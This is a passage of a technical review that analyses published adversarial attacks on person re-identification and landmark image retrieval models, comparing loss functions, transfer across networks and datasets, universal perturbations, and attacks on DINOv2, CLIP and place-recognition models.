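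As printed, Wang and colleagues' formula for D⁺ takes the smallest distance over all the person's pictures, including the one under attack, and marks all of them as perturbed. Read literally, D⁺ is the distance from a picture to itself, which is always zero, so nothing would push the matches away. The caption of their diagram instead pairs the perturbed picture with clean ones, which makes more sense. If those include the clean original, it is the nearest "match" at the start of training, and the mis-ranking loss then also pushes the perturbed picture's features away from the original's.

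### The furthest-negative attack

The furthest-negative attack in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* also pushes the query away from pictures of the same person and pulls it toward pictures of other people, but it computes the noise separately for each picture it attacks. Bouniot and colleagues call the same-person pictures pushing guides and the others pulling guides.

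The attack uses several guides of each kind because several pictures give a better estimate of the best direction than one. The pulling guides all show the same stranger and draw the query towards the middle of that person's cluster of embeddings, close to all of that person's pictures. In tests by Bouniot and colleagues, pulling towards the farthest person's cluster consistently did more damage than pulling towards a random person's. They explain that this puts the stranger's pictures first in the ranking and pictures resembling the query last.

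Gong and colleagues describe the attack as a triplet loss combined with hard-sample mining, which selects the most extreme pairs. This makes it similar to the mis-ranking loss, which also pulls towards the far side of the embedding space. However, the mis-ranking loss pulls towards only one image at a time, the non-match that is currently farthest away. As the embedding moves, another non-match becomes the farthest, and the pull switches to it. This should favour a position that is not very far from any non-match in the batch, rather than one in the middle of a particular non-match's cluster.

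The more practical difference is what the attacker needs once the query is ready. Bouniot and colleagues recommend the furthest-negative attack whenever another picture is available, and their self-metric attack otherwise. A generator needs no second picture, although its noise may suit a query less well than noise optimised for it. The published scores are not enough to tell which is stronger. The example test command in *adv reid* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020), the code for the furthest-negative attack, sets ε to 5, while Wang and colleagues mostly use 16.

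### The generator and what surrounds it

Wang and colleagues use a ResNet-50 as the generator, which turns a picture into a preliminary noise pattern. A second network, the discriminator, produces a map of the picture that helps determine which pixels the noise will change. The attack multiplies the noise by a mask made from this map and adds the result to the picture. The surrogate then computes the altered picture's embedding, and training backpropagates the losses through the surrogate to the generator.

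In UAA-GAN, the discriminator served only to make the noise less conspicuous. Wang and colleagues expect their multi-stage discriminator to improve transfer as well. Defences against adversarial noise had begun to compare information from several layers of a network, and the team reasoned that a discriminator that did the same would force the generator to learn more general patterns.

1. Three convolutional sub-networks receive the picture at full size, at half its height and width, and at a quarter.
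2. The discriminator groups feature maps of equal size from the three sub-networks, which gives a pyramid of four levels, from 1/32 to 1/4 of the picture's scale.
3. Starting from the coarsest level, it doubles the resolution, adds the maps of the next level, and passes the sum on.
4. A few last layers turn the result into the map for choosing pixels.

The mask keeps the noise on the k pixels with the highest probability and sets it to zero on all others. This hard selection has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the probabilities in place of the mask's zeros and ones. The attacker can set k to the total number of pixels, as in the main tests, or to a fraction of it.

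The misclassification loss is computed over the classes on which the surrogate trained. An older form raises the probability of the single least likely person. Wang and colleagues give that person most of the weight, 1 − δ, and spread the remaining δ evenly over every person except the right one. With 751 training people and a δ of 0.1, for example, each of the 750 wrong identities would get 0.1/750 from this spread. Any wrong answer helps the attacker, so the target can be less rigid. Wang and colleagues found that the change made training more stable and the attack more successful.

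The perceptual loss penalizes visible noise. It is 1 minus the MS-SSIM score, which measures how similar two pictures are by comparing their contrast and structure at several scales and their brightness at the coarsest one. Identical pictures score 1. This loss works against the others because the noise that moves an embedding farthest is not usually the least visible. The complete objective is the sum of the discriminator, misclassification, mis-ranking and perceptual losses, with weights on the last two.

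### What the parts add in a white-box test

To compare the losses, Wang and colleagues attacked AlignedReID, a network that compares two people part by part after aligning their bodies. The network was trained on Market-1501. The attack had full access to the network and used ε = 16. The first row gives the network's scores without an attack.

| Loss | Rank-1 | mAP | Drop rate of mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
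| None (clean) | 91.8 | 79.1 | |
| Older misclassification loss | 28.5 | 23.8 | 70% |
| Their misclassification loss | 13.7 | 12.5 | 84% |
| Mis-ranking loss | 4.5 | 5.1 | 94% |
| Their misclassification loss and mis-ranking loss | 1.4 | 2.3 | 97% |

The mis-ranking loss clearly beats both class losses, and adding the better class loss to it helps a little more. The gap to the older class loss is partly an effect of the set-up, since Wang and colleagues report that this loss is incompatible with the perceptual loss, so the fairer comparison is with the other class loss (13.7 against 4.5). They don't report how a plain feature push would have done in the same generator, so the experiment shows that a loss on distances beats a loss on classes, but not that reversing the order beats pushing features away.

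Wang and colleagues attacked ten networks on Market-1501 and compared their method with GAP, an earlier generator-based attack, and PGD, which follows the gradient separately for each picture. The new attack had its largest advantage over the better of these two on AlignedReID, where it reduced Rank-1 to 1.4, compared with 10.1 for GAP and 10.2 for PGD. On a plain ResNet-50, Rank-1 fell to 5.0 with GAP, 4.5 with PGD and 3.7 with the new attack. On a DenseNet-121, PGD and the new attack both reduced it to 1.2. On CUHK03, the new attack did not beat PGD by even half a point in Rank-1 on any network.

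The attack is also no stronger than the plain opposite-direction attack when both have full access to a ResNet-50. On Market-1501, at the same noise limit, the mis-ranking generator reduced mAP from 63.3 to 4.4, a drop rate of 93%, compared with 99% for the opposite-direction attack by Zheng and colleagues. However, the two groups attacked separately trained networks, and noise optimised for one picture has an advantage over a generator's output. Even so, an attacker evidently does not need to know where the non-matches are to push matches out of the top of a ranking.

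The discriminator made a larger difference than the loss. Wang and colleagues replaced their discriminator with PatchGAN, a common design that scores small patches of an image.

| Discriminator | Rank-1 at ε = 10 | mAP at ε = 10 | Rank-1 at ε = 40 | mAP at ε = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGAN | 53.3 | 43.2 | 48.3 | 37.7 |
| Multi-stage | 24.4 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The PatchGAN results look too weak to be a fair baseline. Allowing four times as much noise lowered Rank-1 by only five points. In a separate test at ε = 40, Wang and colleagues added uniform random noise to randomly chosen pixels of the query, which left Rank-1 at 51.1. A generator trained with access to the surrogate should do far better than random noise, but the PatchGAN version did hardly any better. The training may have failed, or its noise may have stayed well below the limit. The multi-stage discriminator both evaluates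 the noise and supplies the map for choosing pixels, so replacing it affects both steps. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the PatchGAN version chose its pixels.

The attack also depends heavily on the noise limit, ε. With the full objective, Rank-1 was 0.1 at ε = 20, 1.4 at ε = 16 and 24.4 at ε = 10. Lowering the limit from 16 to 10 therefore raised Rank-1 by 23 points, compared with about 12 for removing the mis-ranking loss.

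Restricting the noise to fewer pixels had an even larger effect. Rank-1 rose from 1.4 to 39.3 when the noise covered half the picture and to 72.7 when it covered a quarter. Wang and colleagues then allowed stronger noise on the remaining pixels, without giving the new limit, and Rank-1 fell to 0.3 with a quarter of the pixels and 8.2 with a sixteenth. They call a thirty-second the smallest workable share, although Rank-1 was 59.4 there, meaning well over half the queries still returned a match first. Most of the pixels the attack chose were in the top half of the picture, where the upper body is, so the embedding probably depends heavily on upper-body clothes and build.

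### Transfer to other datasets

All the transfer tests use AlignedReID as the surrogate, with ε = 16 as the general limit. In the cross-dataset tests, the target is another AlignedReID network, trained and tested on a different dataset. The table lists the transfer scores with the clean scores and, where Wang and colleagues report it, the white-box result on the same target.

| Generator trained on | Target dataset | Clean Rank-1 | White-box Rank-1 | Transfer Rank-1 | Clean mAP | Transfer mAP |
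|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | CUHK03 | 61.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 59.6 | 6.0 |
| CUHK03 | Market-1501 | 91.8 | 1.4 | 34.3 | 79.1 | 28.2 |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | not given | not given | 17.7 | not given | 14.2 |
| Market-1501 | MSMT17 | not given | not given | 35.1 | not given | 27.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack's success rate across datasets is almost as good as in the white-box attack, and Gong and colleagues repeat this claim for black-box attacks in general. Only the first row supports it, with a drop rate of mAP of 90%, compared with 96% for the white-box attack. In the opposite direction, the drop rate is 64%, compared with 97%. About a third of the queries on Market-1501 still found a match first, compared with about one in seventy under the white-box attack. The white-box Rank-1 score on CUHK03 may be a copying error, since the Rank-1, Rank-5 and Rank-10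 scores are identical to those on Market-1501.

The missing clean score for DukeMTMC is probably close to the mAP of 69.7 that Bian and colleagues later reported for AlignedReID on that dataset. Their clean score for the same network on Market-1501 is 79.1, exactly the score Wang and colleagues report, so the two groups probably used the same or very similar models. With a clean score of 69.7, the drop rate on DukeMTMC would be about 80%, which is high but lower than in a white-box attack.

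Wang and colleagues base their claim that the attack works in real scenes on the MSMT17 row, because that dataset covers many places and times of day. It is also the least informative row. The remaining mAP of 27.0 means the attack removed half of the clean mAP if that was 54, but a quarter if it was 36. The lower clean figure is plausible, because large and varied galleries tend to give low clean scores.

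Wang and colleagues also uploaded perturbed pictures of people with backpacks to a commercial Baidu service that lists a person's attributes, and the service no longer reported the backpacks. However, this is a classification task rather than retrieval, and they show six successful pictures, with noise limits from 20 to 40, but give no success rate. The test also needed a random-noise control, because random noise alone did substantial harm to AlignedReID at ε = 40.

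### Transfer to other networks, and to both at once

Wang and colleagues tested transfer across models by changing the target's architecture while keeping the queries from Market-1501, and then changed the dataset as well. PCB divides the body into horizontal strips and describes each one, HACNN uses attention, and LSRO is a DenseNet-121 trained with extra artificial images. The generator in every row below learned from AlignedReID on Market-1501.

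| Target | Dataset | Clean Rank-1 | White-box Rank-1 | Transfer Rank-1 | Clean mAP | Transfer mAP | Drop rate of mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | Market-1501 | 88.6 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 70.7 | 22.9 | 68% |
| HACNN | Market-1501 | 90.6 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 75.3 | 13.4 | 82% |
| LSRO | Market-1501 | 89.9 | 0.9 | 17.0 | 77.2 | 14.8 | 81% |
| PCB | CUHK03 | 50.6 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 83% |
| HACNN | CUHK03 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 47.6 | 4.6 | 90% |
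| LSRO | DukeMTMC | 72.0 | 0.7 | 19.4 | 55.2 | 15.2 | 72% |
| MuDeep | CUHK03 | 32.1 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 16.2 | 46% |

In the test on MuDeep, a network with an Inception-v3 backbone, the attack changed only 4,000 pixels, about an eighth of a 256-by-128 image. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they raised the noise limit to compensate, so MuDeep's row is hard to compare with the others.

The damage to every other target is substantial, and Wang and colleagues express surprise that the attack still works when both the model and the dataset change. More surprisingly, it works better on PCB and HACNN than when only the model changes. Changing the architecture alone removed 68% of PCB's mAP, and changing the dataset as well removed 83%. A change of dataset should not in itself make an attack stronger, so CUHK03 must be an easier target than Market-1501. The lower clean scores on CUHK03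 support this, because a smaller shift of the query is enough to mix up matches and non-matches if a network already has trouble separating them. LSRO was tested on DukeMTMC instead of CUHK03, and it lost a smaller share of its mAP there than on Market-1501.

CUHK03 was the target in three of the four combined tests and in the one cross-dataset test that came close to the white-box result. Wang and colleagues chose the combinations for the combined tests at random, so there is no sign that they picked CUHK03 to make the attack look stronger. A generator trained on CUHK03 did much less damage when used against Market-1501 than one trained on Market-1501 did against CUHK03. CUHK03 has fewer than half as many pictures as Market-1501, which gives a generator less variety to learn from. This asymmetry would appear if CUHK03 were easier to attack or if it were a poorer training set, and the tests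 do not separate the two explanations.

PCB resisted both the white-box and the transferred attack best on Market-1501. Wang and colleagues suggest that further processing the query and hiding the test procedure may have protected it, since PCB combines an image's features with those of its mirror image. But on CUHK03, PCB lost nearly all its performance to the white-box attack and most of its mAP to the transferred one, so the protection is slight at best.

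### Whether the fault lies in the networks or the data

Wang and colleagues argue from the transfer tests that the vulnerability of re-id systems should come from flaws in the networks, because the noise works across models. They accept that differences between datasets lower a system's accuracy, but argue that these can't be what makes it vulnerable, because the noise also works across datasets.

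The first step is reasonable if it means only that the weakness is not peculiar to one dataset. The data could still be the cause, because all four datasets consist of upright pedestrians in tight crops, and clothing is a useful cue in each. Networks trained on any of them could come to rely on the same fragile cues, and noise that spoils those cues would then transfer between datasets.

The second step is weaker because AlignedReID, PCB, HACNN and LSRO were all trained on Market-1501 in the cross-model tests. Noise would be expected to transfer between them whether the fault lay in the networks or entirely in Market-1501's images. The combined tests rule out a fault confined to Market-1501, but not one common to re-id datasets. The damage also varied with the dataset, with drop rates from 64% to 90% for the same architecture, so the data affect at least how well the noise transfers.

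This conclusion is also in some tension with the premise of the attack. Wang and colleagues built their generator and discriminator on the view that adversarial examples are "features rather than bugs", meaning that the noise consists of patterns that people hardly notice but that help a network tell pictures apart in its training data. Much of the weakness would then come from the training data. The cross-dataset tests change the queries and the target's training data together. A direct test would give the same perturbed queries to networks that differ only in their training data, and then to networks that differ only in architecture.

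### How much of the transfer comes from the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that the mis-ranking loss should help transfer because it suits any task where the people in the test set did not appear in training. Their ablations do not test this, because they compare losses and discriminators only in white-box tests on a single network. The transfer tables contain only the complete attack, with no results for a generator without the mis-ranking loss, for GAP or PGD, or for random noise at ε = 16. White-box strength is also a poor guide to transfer. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, adding momentum slightly weakened the attack on the surrogate but strengthened it on other networks.

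LSRO is a DenseNet-121, so the mis-ranking generator can be roughly compared with a plain feature push. The generator removed 81% of LSRO's mAP. In the transfer test by Zheng and colleagues, also on Market-1501 and at ε = 16, opposite-direction noise from a ResNet-50 removed 89% of a DenseNet-121's mAP. The surrogates and the training of the targets differed, and Zheng and colleagues optimised the noise for each query. The comparison therefore cannot show that the feature push transfers better, but it does not support the idea that transfer requires a ranking-based loss.

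The discriminator may also help much less in transfer than it did in the white-box test. Bian and colleagues used the generator and discriminator designs in their own attack, with a feature-pushing loss and a training scheme aimed at transfer. They tested it at ε = 8 on eight networks that differed from the surrogates in both architecture and training data. The attack reduced the average mAP from 76.7 to 23.3 with the discriminator and to 25.2 without it. This gain of about two points is much smaller than the 22 points that Wang and colleagues found over PatchGAN at ε = 10.

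Bian and colleagues also retested the mis-ranking attack on these eight targets. Its mDR was 43.8%, compared with 40.2% for a generator of the same design trained to push features. This small advantage may not come from the mis-ranking loss, because the complete attack also includes the misclassification loss.

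## One perturbation for every landmark query

A universal perturbation, the same pattern for every query, has to work on photographs of different buildings from different angles, so it can't exploit the details of any one picture.

The idea comes from classification and has since spread to re-id and landmark retrieval. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with discovering that one faint pattern can make a classifier mislabel most natural pictures. Their explanation is that different parts of the boundaries between classes are correlated in the space of all possible pictures, where each pixel value is a coordinate. A change in one of a few directions can therefore carry many pictures across their nearest boundary. Retrieval has no class boundaries, so a universal pattern has to change distances instead.

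Li and colleagues computed universal patterns for six landmark models. The models combine three backbones (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101) with two kinds of pooling. Max pooling, or MAC, keeps the largest value x in each feature map. Generalised-mean pooling, or GeM, computes

((1/N) Σ xᵖ)^(1/p)

over the N positions in the map. This is the ordinary mean at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. All six models started from ImageNet weights and then learned from SfM-120k, a larger set of photographs from the same Flickr collection as SfM-30k.

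Li and colleagues generate the noise from SfM-30k and test it on Oxford and Paris, so every drop rate they report is for unseen galleries. They never give a value for the noise limit ε, which makes their drop rates hard to compare with those of attacks at a known limit, such as 8 or 16.

### Three objectives from one set of clusters

All three objectives use the same clusters. Li and colleagues used the surrogate to compute embeddings for 6,403 validation pictures from SfM-30k, then grouped the pictures by k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of a set of centres. Each picture's cluster number serves as its pseudo-label, so the attacker needs no true labels. The clusters also reflect similarity in the surrogate's embeddings, which Li and colleagues expect to help the attack.

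The label-wise objective treats the clusters as classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the cluster, then minimised

max(Z_t − max_{i≠t} Z_i, 0)

where Z_i is the classifier's score for cluster i and t is the clean query's cluster. The loss reaches zero as soon as any other cluster has the highest score. That cluster may be right next to the original one, so the query's matches can still be close.

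The pair-wise objective is the triplet loss

max(α + d(f_far, f′) − d(f_near, f′), 0)

where f′ is the perturbed query's embedding, f_near belongs to a picture from the query's own cluster, f_far belongs to one from the farthest cluster, and α is a margin. It resembles the mis-ranking loss but chooses its pictures by cluster instead of by identity.

The list-wise objective takes in the order of all the clusters. Li and colleagues sampled pictures from each cluster, ranked the clusters by distance from the clean query, and defined the reverse of that order as ideal. To measure how close a list comes to the ideal, they used normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard score for search results that gives the top places the most weight. Its unnormalised form is

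DCG = Σ (2^{y_i} − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

where y_i is the rating of the picture at rank i. Dividing by the DCG of the ideal order gives NDCG, which is at most 1.

Suppose there are four pictures, rated from 0 for the nearest to the clean query to 3 for the farthest.

| Ratings from the top of the list | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (clean order) | 5.15 | 0.548 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 5.41 | 0.576 |
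| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 9.13 | 0.972 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (fully reversed) | 9.39 | 1 |

Swapping the first and last pictures raises NDCG by 0.424, about fifteen times as much as swapping the middle two. The objective covers the whole list, but most of the reward comes from bringing the farthest cluster to the top, which the pair-wise objective also does.

### A gradient for a score that jumps

NDCG depends only on the order of the pictures. A small change in the noise usually doesn't change that order, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Li and colleagues instead used a method from search engine training that approximates the gradient from pairs of pictures.

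Take a pair in which the reversed order puts picture j below picture k, and let d_j and d_k be their distances from the perturbed query. The attack should increase d_j and reduce d_k. The pair contributes

w_jk (∂d_j/∂δ − ∂d_k/∂δ), with w_jk = |ΔNDCG_jk| / (1 + e^{d_j − d_k})

to the direction in which the noise δ moves. ΔNDCG_jk is the change in the score if the two pictures swapped places, so pairs that matter more to the ranking get more weight. The denominator reduces the weight of pairs already in the desired order.

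This reduction is mild because, if the embeddings have length 1, the distances lie between 0 and 2 and the fraction 1 / (1 + e^{d_j − d_k}) stays between 0.12 and 0.88. A pair therefore still influences the noise after its order has flipped, whereas a triplet stops contributing once it satisfies the margin.

### Searching for one pattern

The search goes through the 1,691 training queries repeatedly.

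1. Resize the query to a random size, roughly keeping its proportions, and resize the noise to match.
2. Add the noise, clip the result to valid pixel values, and compute the gradient of the chosen objective with respect to the noise.
3. Scale the gradient so that its absolute values sum to 1, and add it to the momentum, the fading running total of earlier gradients.
4. Move every noise value by a fixed step, using only the sign of the running total, and clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
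5. If the noise is saturated, halve all its values.

Chaubey and colleagues define the saturation rate as the share of noise values that have reached the limit, ε. Once a value is at ε, clipping cancels any further step in the same direction. If most values are at the limit, new queries can hardly change the noise pattern, and halving the values makes room for further updates.

The random resizing prepares the noise for systems that accept pictures of many sizes. To test its effect, Li and colleagues varied the range of training sizes for two models with GeM pooling and measured the mean drop rate.

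| Training size in pixels | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 362 only | 16.89% | 25.87% |
| 1024 only | 24.69% | 30.42% |
| 768 to 1024 | 39.21% | 42.08% |
| 512 to 1024 | 51.41% | 55.02% |
| 256 to 1024 | 56.88% | 63.72% |
| 128 to 1024 | 53.21% | 61.93% |

The retrieval models were trained at 362 pixels, yet fixing the noise at that size gave the weakest attack. The best range of sizes more than doubled the drop rate of either fixed size. Including very small pictures reduced the drop rate slightly.

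### Damage without a change of network

The mean drop rates below are for noise computed on the same model that it attacks.

| Model | Label-wise | Pair-wise | List-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.47% | 44.35% | 48.33% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.51% | 54.12% | 56.88% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.80% | 66.94% | 67.96% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.60% | 62.64% | 63.72% |
| ResNet-101, MAC | 31.27% | 59.71% | 62.60% |
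| ResNet-101, GeM | 23.76% | 66.69% | 68.47% |

On ResNet-101 with GeM, one fixed pattern of list-wise noise cut the Medium mAP by about two thirds in two cities it was not designed for, from 63.1 to 23.2 on Revisited Oxford and from 74.1 to 25.2 on Revisited Paris.

Moving from labels to pairs made a large difference on four of the six models, up to 43 percentage points. Moving from pairs to the whole list added only one to four points. Li and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the extra ranking information, but it is not consistent across datasets. On the original Paris6k, pair-wise noise lowered mAP more than list-wise noise did for both VGG-16 models (to 23.8 against 25.4 with MAC, and to 30.9 against 32.3 with GeM).

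Queries perturbed with the pair-wise and list-wise objectives also retrieved similar pictures. On ResNet-101 with GeM, both often retrieved sculptures and oil paintings, while label-wise noise retrieved dogs. Li and colleagues explain that both objectives pull towards the farthest cluster to some degree, as the NDCG example suggests.

In these white-box tests, resizing images during training mattered more than the choice between pair-wise and list-wise objectives. On the AlexNet and VGG-16 models with GeM, noise from the list-wise objective, the strongest, had mean drop rates of 24.69% and 30.42% when trained only at 1024 pixels. Noise from the weaker label-wise objective, presumably trained on the full range of sizes, reached 43.51% and 57.60%.

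Universal noise seems to do less damage than noise tailored to each image. Zhao and colleagues attacked two models with almost the same clean scores. Their image-specific generator reduced mAP on Oxford5k to 13.7 for ResNet-101 with GeM and 8.0 for VGG-16 with MAC, while the universal patterns reduced it to 31.7 and 35.6, respectively. However, the generator had a generous noise limit of 25.5, and the limit for the universal patterns is unknown, so some of the gap may come from the amount of noise.

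### Changing the pooling, then the backbone

Li and colleagues then tested each model's list-wise noise on all six models. Each row of the table is a surrogate, each column is a target, and the numbers are mean drop rates in per cent.

| Surrogate | AlexNet MAC | AlexNet GeM | VGG MAC | VGG GeM | ResNet MAC | ResNet GeM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet MAC | 48.33 | 34.94 | 13.60 | 10.78 | 8.57 | 11.27 |
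| AlexNet GeM | 38.18 | 56.88 | 14.31 | 12.00 | 7.64 | 12.22 |
| VGG MAC | 14.68 | 15.26 | 67.96 | 60.16 | 18.46 | 19.32 |
| VGG GeM | 15.66 | 16.30 | 66.16 | 63.72 | 18.24 | 19.87 |
| ResNet MAC | 16.38 | 15.53 | 23.59 | 19.62 | 62.60 | 58.25 |
| ResNet GeM | 14.27 | 14.29 | 23.94 | 22.35 | 67.91 | 68.47 |

The mean drop rate averages 61% when the surrogate and target models are the same, 54% when only the pooling differs, and 16% when the backbone differs. For example, noise generated on ResNet-101 with GeM has a mean drop rate of 67.91% on ResNet-101 with MAC, but only 23.94% on VGG-16 with MAC and 14.27% on AlexNet with MAC.

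Noise from ResNet-101 with GeM harmed the MAC version more than that model's own noise did (67.91% against 62.60%), so a white-box result is not always the most that a method can achieve. On VGG-16 and ResNet-101, noise also kept more of its effect when moved from GeM to MAC than from MAC to GeM. This may be because max pooling passes a gradient back through only one position in each feature map, whereas GeM spreads it over every active position, which may give the search a steadier signal. On AlexNet, however, noise kept less of its effect when moved from GeM to MAC, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

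Universal noise seems to transfer less well between backbones than the noise from Zhao and colleagues' generator. On Paris6k, the generator's drop rate was 54% from VGG-16 to ResNet-101 and 42% in the opposite direction. The corresponding averages for universal noise are 19% and 22%, over a wider set of scores. A single pattern may transfer less well than noise tailored to each image, but the limits may again explain the difference.

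Li and colleagues did not repeat the matrix with pair-wise or label-wise noise, so it cannot show whether attacking the whole ranking helps transfer. They also did not test whether random resizing improves transfer to another backbone. All six target models were trained on the same landmark photographs, so the matrix does not measure transfer to models trained on different data.

### Imitating a hidden system from its rankings

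Because the backbone matters so much, Li and colleagues also tried to build a better surrogate for a system whose weights are hidden. Their method, ranking distillation, trains a substitute network to reproduce the ranked lists the system returns.

The training has a coarse and a fine stage. In the coarse stage, the attacker divides a long ranked list into bins and takes one picture from each, which gives a short list that still covers the whole range. If the hidden system ranks picture a above picture b for query q, the substitute's loss for that pair is

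max(d(q, a) − d(q, b) + β, 0)

with more weight on pictures near the top. The margin β prevents the substitute from placing every picture at the same point, which would otherwise satisfy the loss. The fine stage repeats this with the top results only, at a lower learning rate and a smaller margin. The attacker then computes universal noise on the substitute and adds it to queries for the real system.

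Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows the hidden network's architecture, because they expect distillation into a different architecture to fail. The table compares the distilled substitute with other surrogates that have the correct architecture.

| Surrogate | AlexNet, GeM | VGG-16, GeM |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.53% | 1.66% |
| ImageNet weights | 32.98% | 28.85% |
| Distilled from rankings | 39.72% | 44.68% |
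| The target itself | 56.88% | 63.72% |

Distillation recovers about 70% of the white-box drop rate for both targets. It outperforms the ImageNet network by much more on VGG-16 than on AlexNet, where using the rankings adds less than seven points.

The ImageNet surrogate had never been trained to retrieve landmarks, but its noise did more damage than noise from any landmark model with a different backbone. Architecture alone cannot explain this, because noise from an untrained copy of the same architecture did almost no damage. The target was fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights and evidently kept many of their weaknesses.

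Models in the transfer matrix that have the same backbone but different pooling probably also share their starting weights, so their similarity may come as much from those weights as from the architecture. Testing two ResNet-101 networks trained separately from scratch would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the architecture.

The random-weight surrogate also serves as a rough control for noise strength. If its noise had the same limit as the other perturbations and came as close to that limit, then a pattern of that strength has little effect by itself on these models. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, random noise harmed re-id networks.

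Li and colleagues also tested 100 Oxford and Paris pictures on Google Images. On average, 62.85% of the results for a clean picture were missing from the results for its perturbed version. They could not compute mAP because nobody has labelled which pictures in Google's collection are matches. They also report no comparison with harmless edits or random noise, which could also replace some results, so the figure does not measure how much retrieval quality fell.

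### Steering a query towards a chosen picture

An attack designed for one picture at a time faces the same obstacle when the network changes. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) wanted to let people search with a private photograph without uploading it. They altered an unrelated picture, usually of a flower, until its embedding matched that of the private photograph. Searching with the flower should return the results for the building in the private photograph.

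With x as the altered picture, x_c as the original flower and x_t as the private photograph, the method minimises

ℓ(x, x_t) + λ‖x − x_c‖²

where ℓ measures how far the network's output for the flower is from its output for the photograph. The second term keeps the picture close to the original flower. In most tests Tolias and colleagues set λ to zero, because a search that starts from the flower tends to end at a picture that still looks like one. They did not impose a fixed noise limit.

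They tried several versions of ℓ. The simplest compares the final embeddings, so it depends on the kind of pooling. Another compares every value in the feature maps, which works for any pooling but can make the outlines of the hidden photograph visible in the flower. A third compares only the distribution of values within each feature map, not their positions, so it does not reveal the photograph's layout and works for any pooling that ignores position.

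Here, the attack succeeds if the flower gets nearly the same mAP as the private photograph would. A large fall in mAP, which would otherwise indicate success, means it has failed.

Not knowing the pooling method hardly weakened the attack. On Revisited Paris with AlexNet, images made for GeM pooling lost at most 4.4 points of mAP with four other pooling methods. Images made to match the distributions lost at most 0.8 points with any of the five.

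The attack was harder at a resolution not used in the optimisation. A ResNet-18 search at 512 pixels scored 49.7 mAP with the real query, and 20.7 points less with a flower image whose noise had been optimised at several other sizes. Blurring the image before shrinking it during the optimisation reduced the gap to 11.9 points. Tolias and colleagues explain that adversarial noise tends to be fine-grained, and that different ways of shrinking an image treat fine detail differently. This may also be why fixed-size training weakened the universal patterns so much.

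Tolias and colleagues optimised flower images on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together, but the images no longer retrieved the hidden buildings when used as queries with VGG-16. The mAP fell from 54.0 to 6.6 on Revisited Paris and from 38.1 to 3.2 on Revisited Oxford. The researchers conclude that transfer to a new network is harder in retrieval than in classification.

Despite this failure, noise made for one picture can still hide its matches on another network. Tolias and colleagues need the embedding to land near one particular point, whereas an attacker who only wants to spoil a ranking can move it in many directions. The generator of Zhao and colleagues spoiled rankings across backbones with considerable success. In both landmark studies, noise transfers much better to a different pooling method than to a different backbone.

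### Transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP

Published tests of universal noise on landmark models appear to cover only AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101. Researchers have attacked newer networks with noise computed separately for each query, mostly in white-box tests.

Many current systems use DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average embedding to make the angles between features meaningful, then pushed the features away from their original direction. The mAP on the Medium setting of Revisited Oxford fell from 67.3 to 1.1 for the smallest version of DINOv2 and from 72.9 to 7.5 for the largest.

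*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) used less noise, ε = 3, and still reduced the smallest version's Easy mAP from 84.5 to below 1. Mirroring the perturbed picture before the search restored the mAP to 82.0 when the noise came from a plain iterative attack, but only to 4.0 when the attack had averaged its gradients over randomly transformed copies. Varied training therefore matters for a transformer too, though here it protected the noise from a change to the picture rather than to the network.

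CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, is equally vulnerable. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked a version with a modern convolutional backbone at ε = 4. The attack pushed the embedding away from that of the clean image, without access to the gallery, and brought the Medium mAP close to zero on both Revisited Oxford and Revisited Paris.

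In the related task of place recognition, a robot or vehicle finds its position by retrieving photographs with known locations. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two models built on DINOv2. Their attack uses the gallery's embeddings to increase the query's distance from its nearest match and reduce its distance from its nearest non-match. At ε = 1, Rank-1 was at most 0.2% on all four test collections, compared with averages of 84.2% and 87.9% without the attack.

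Kira and colleagues then trained both models to resist such attacks. Average Rank-1 at ε = 2 rose from zero to 46.1% and 49.8%, but Rank-1 on clean queries fell by 12 to 14 points. They did not test the defended models with noise from other networks.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) ran a transfer test that included SALAD, a model that uses DINOv2. They computed noise for each query on MixVPR, a place-recognition network, with the one-step fast-gradient method, then gave the perturbed queries to SALAD and two other models.

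| Model | Clean Rank-1 | Perturbed Rank-1 | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR (surrogate) | 86.2 | 24.5 | 72% |
| NetVLAD | 68.0 | 45.6 | 33% |
| SALAD | 84.8 | 67.9 | 20% |
| AP-GeM | 71.1 | 60.2 | 15% |

SALAD lost a larger share of its Rank-1 than the older AP-GeM did, so DINOv2 did not make SALAD unusually resistant. The losses are modest in all three cases, but a one-step attack from one surrogate is a weak test of transfer. Malone and colleagues also give no noise limit, and they chose matches and non-matches using the queries' true locations, which a real attacker might not know.

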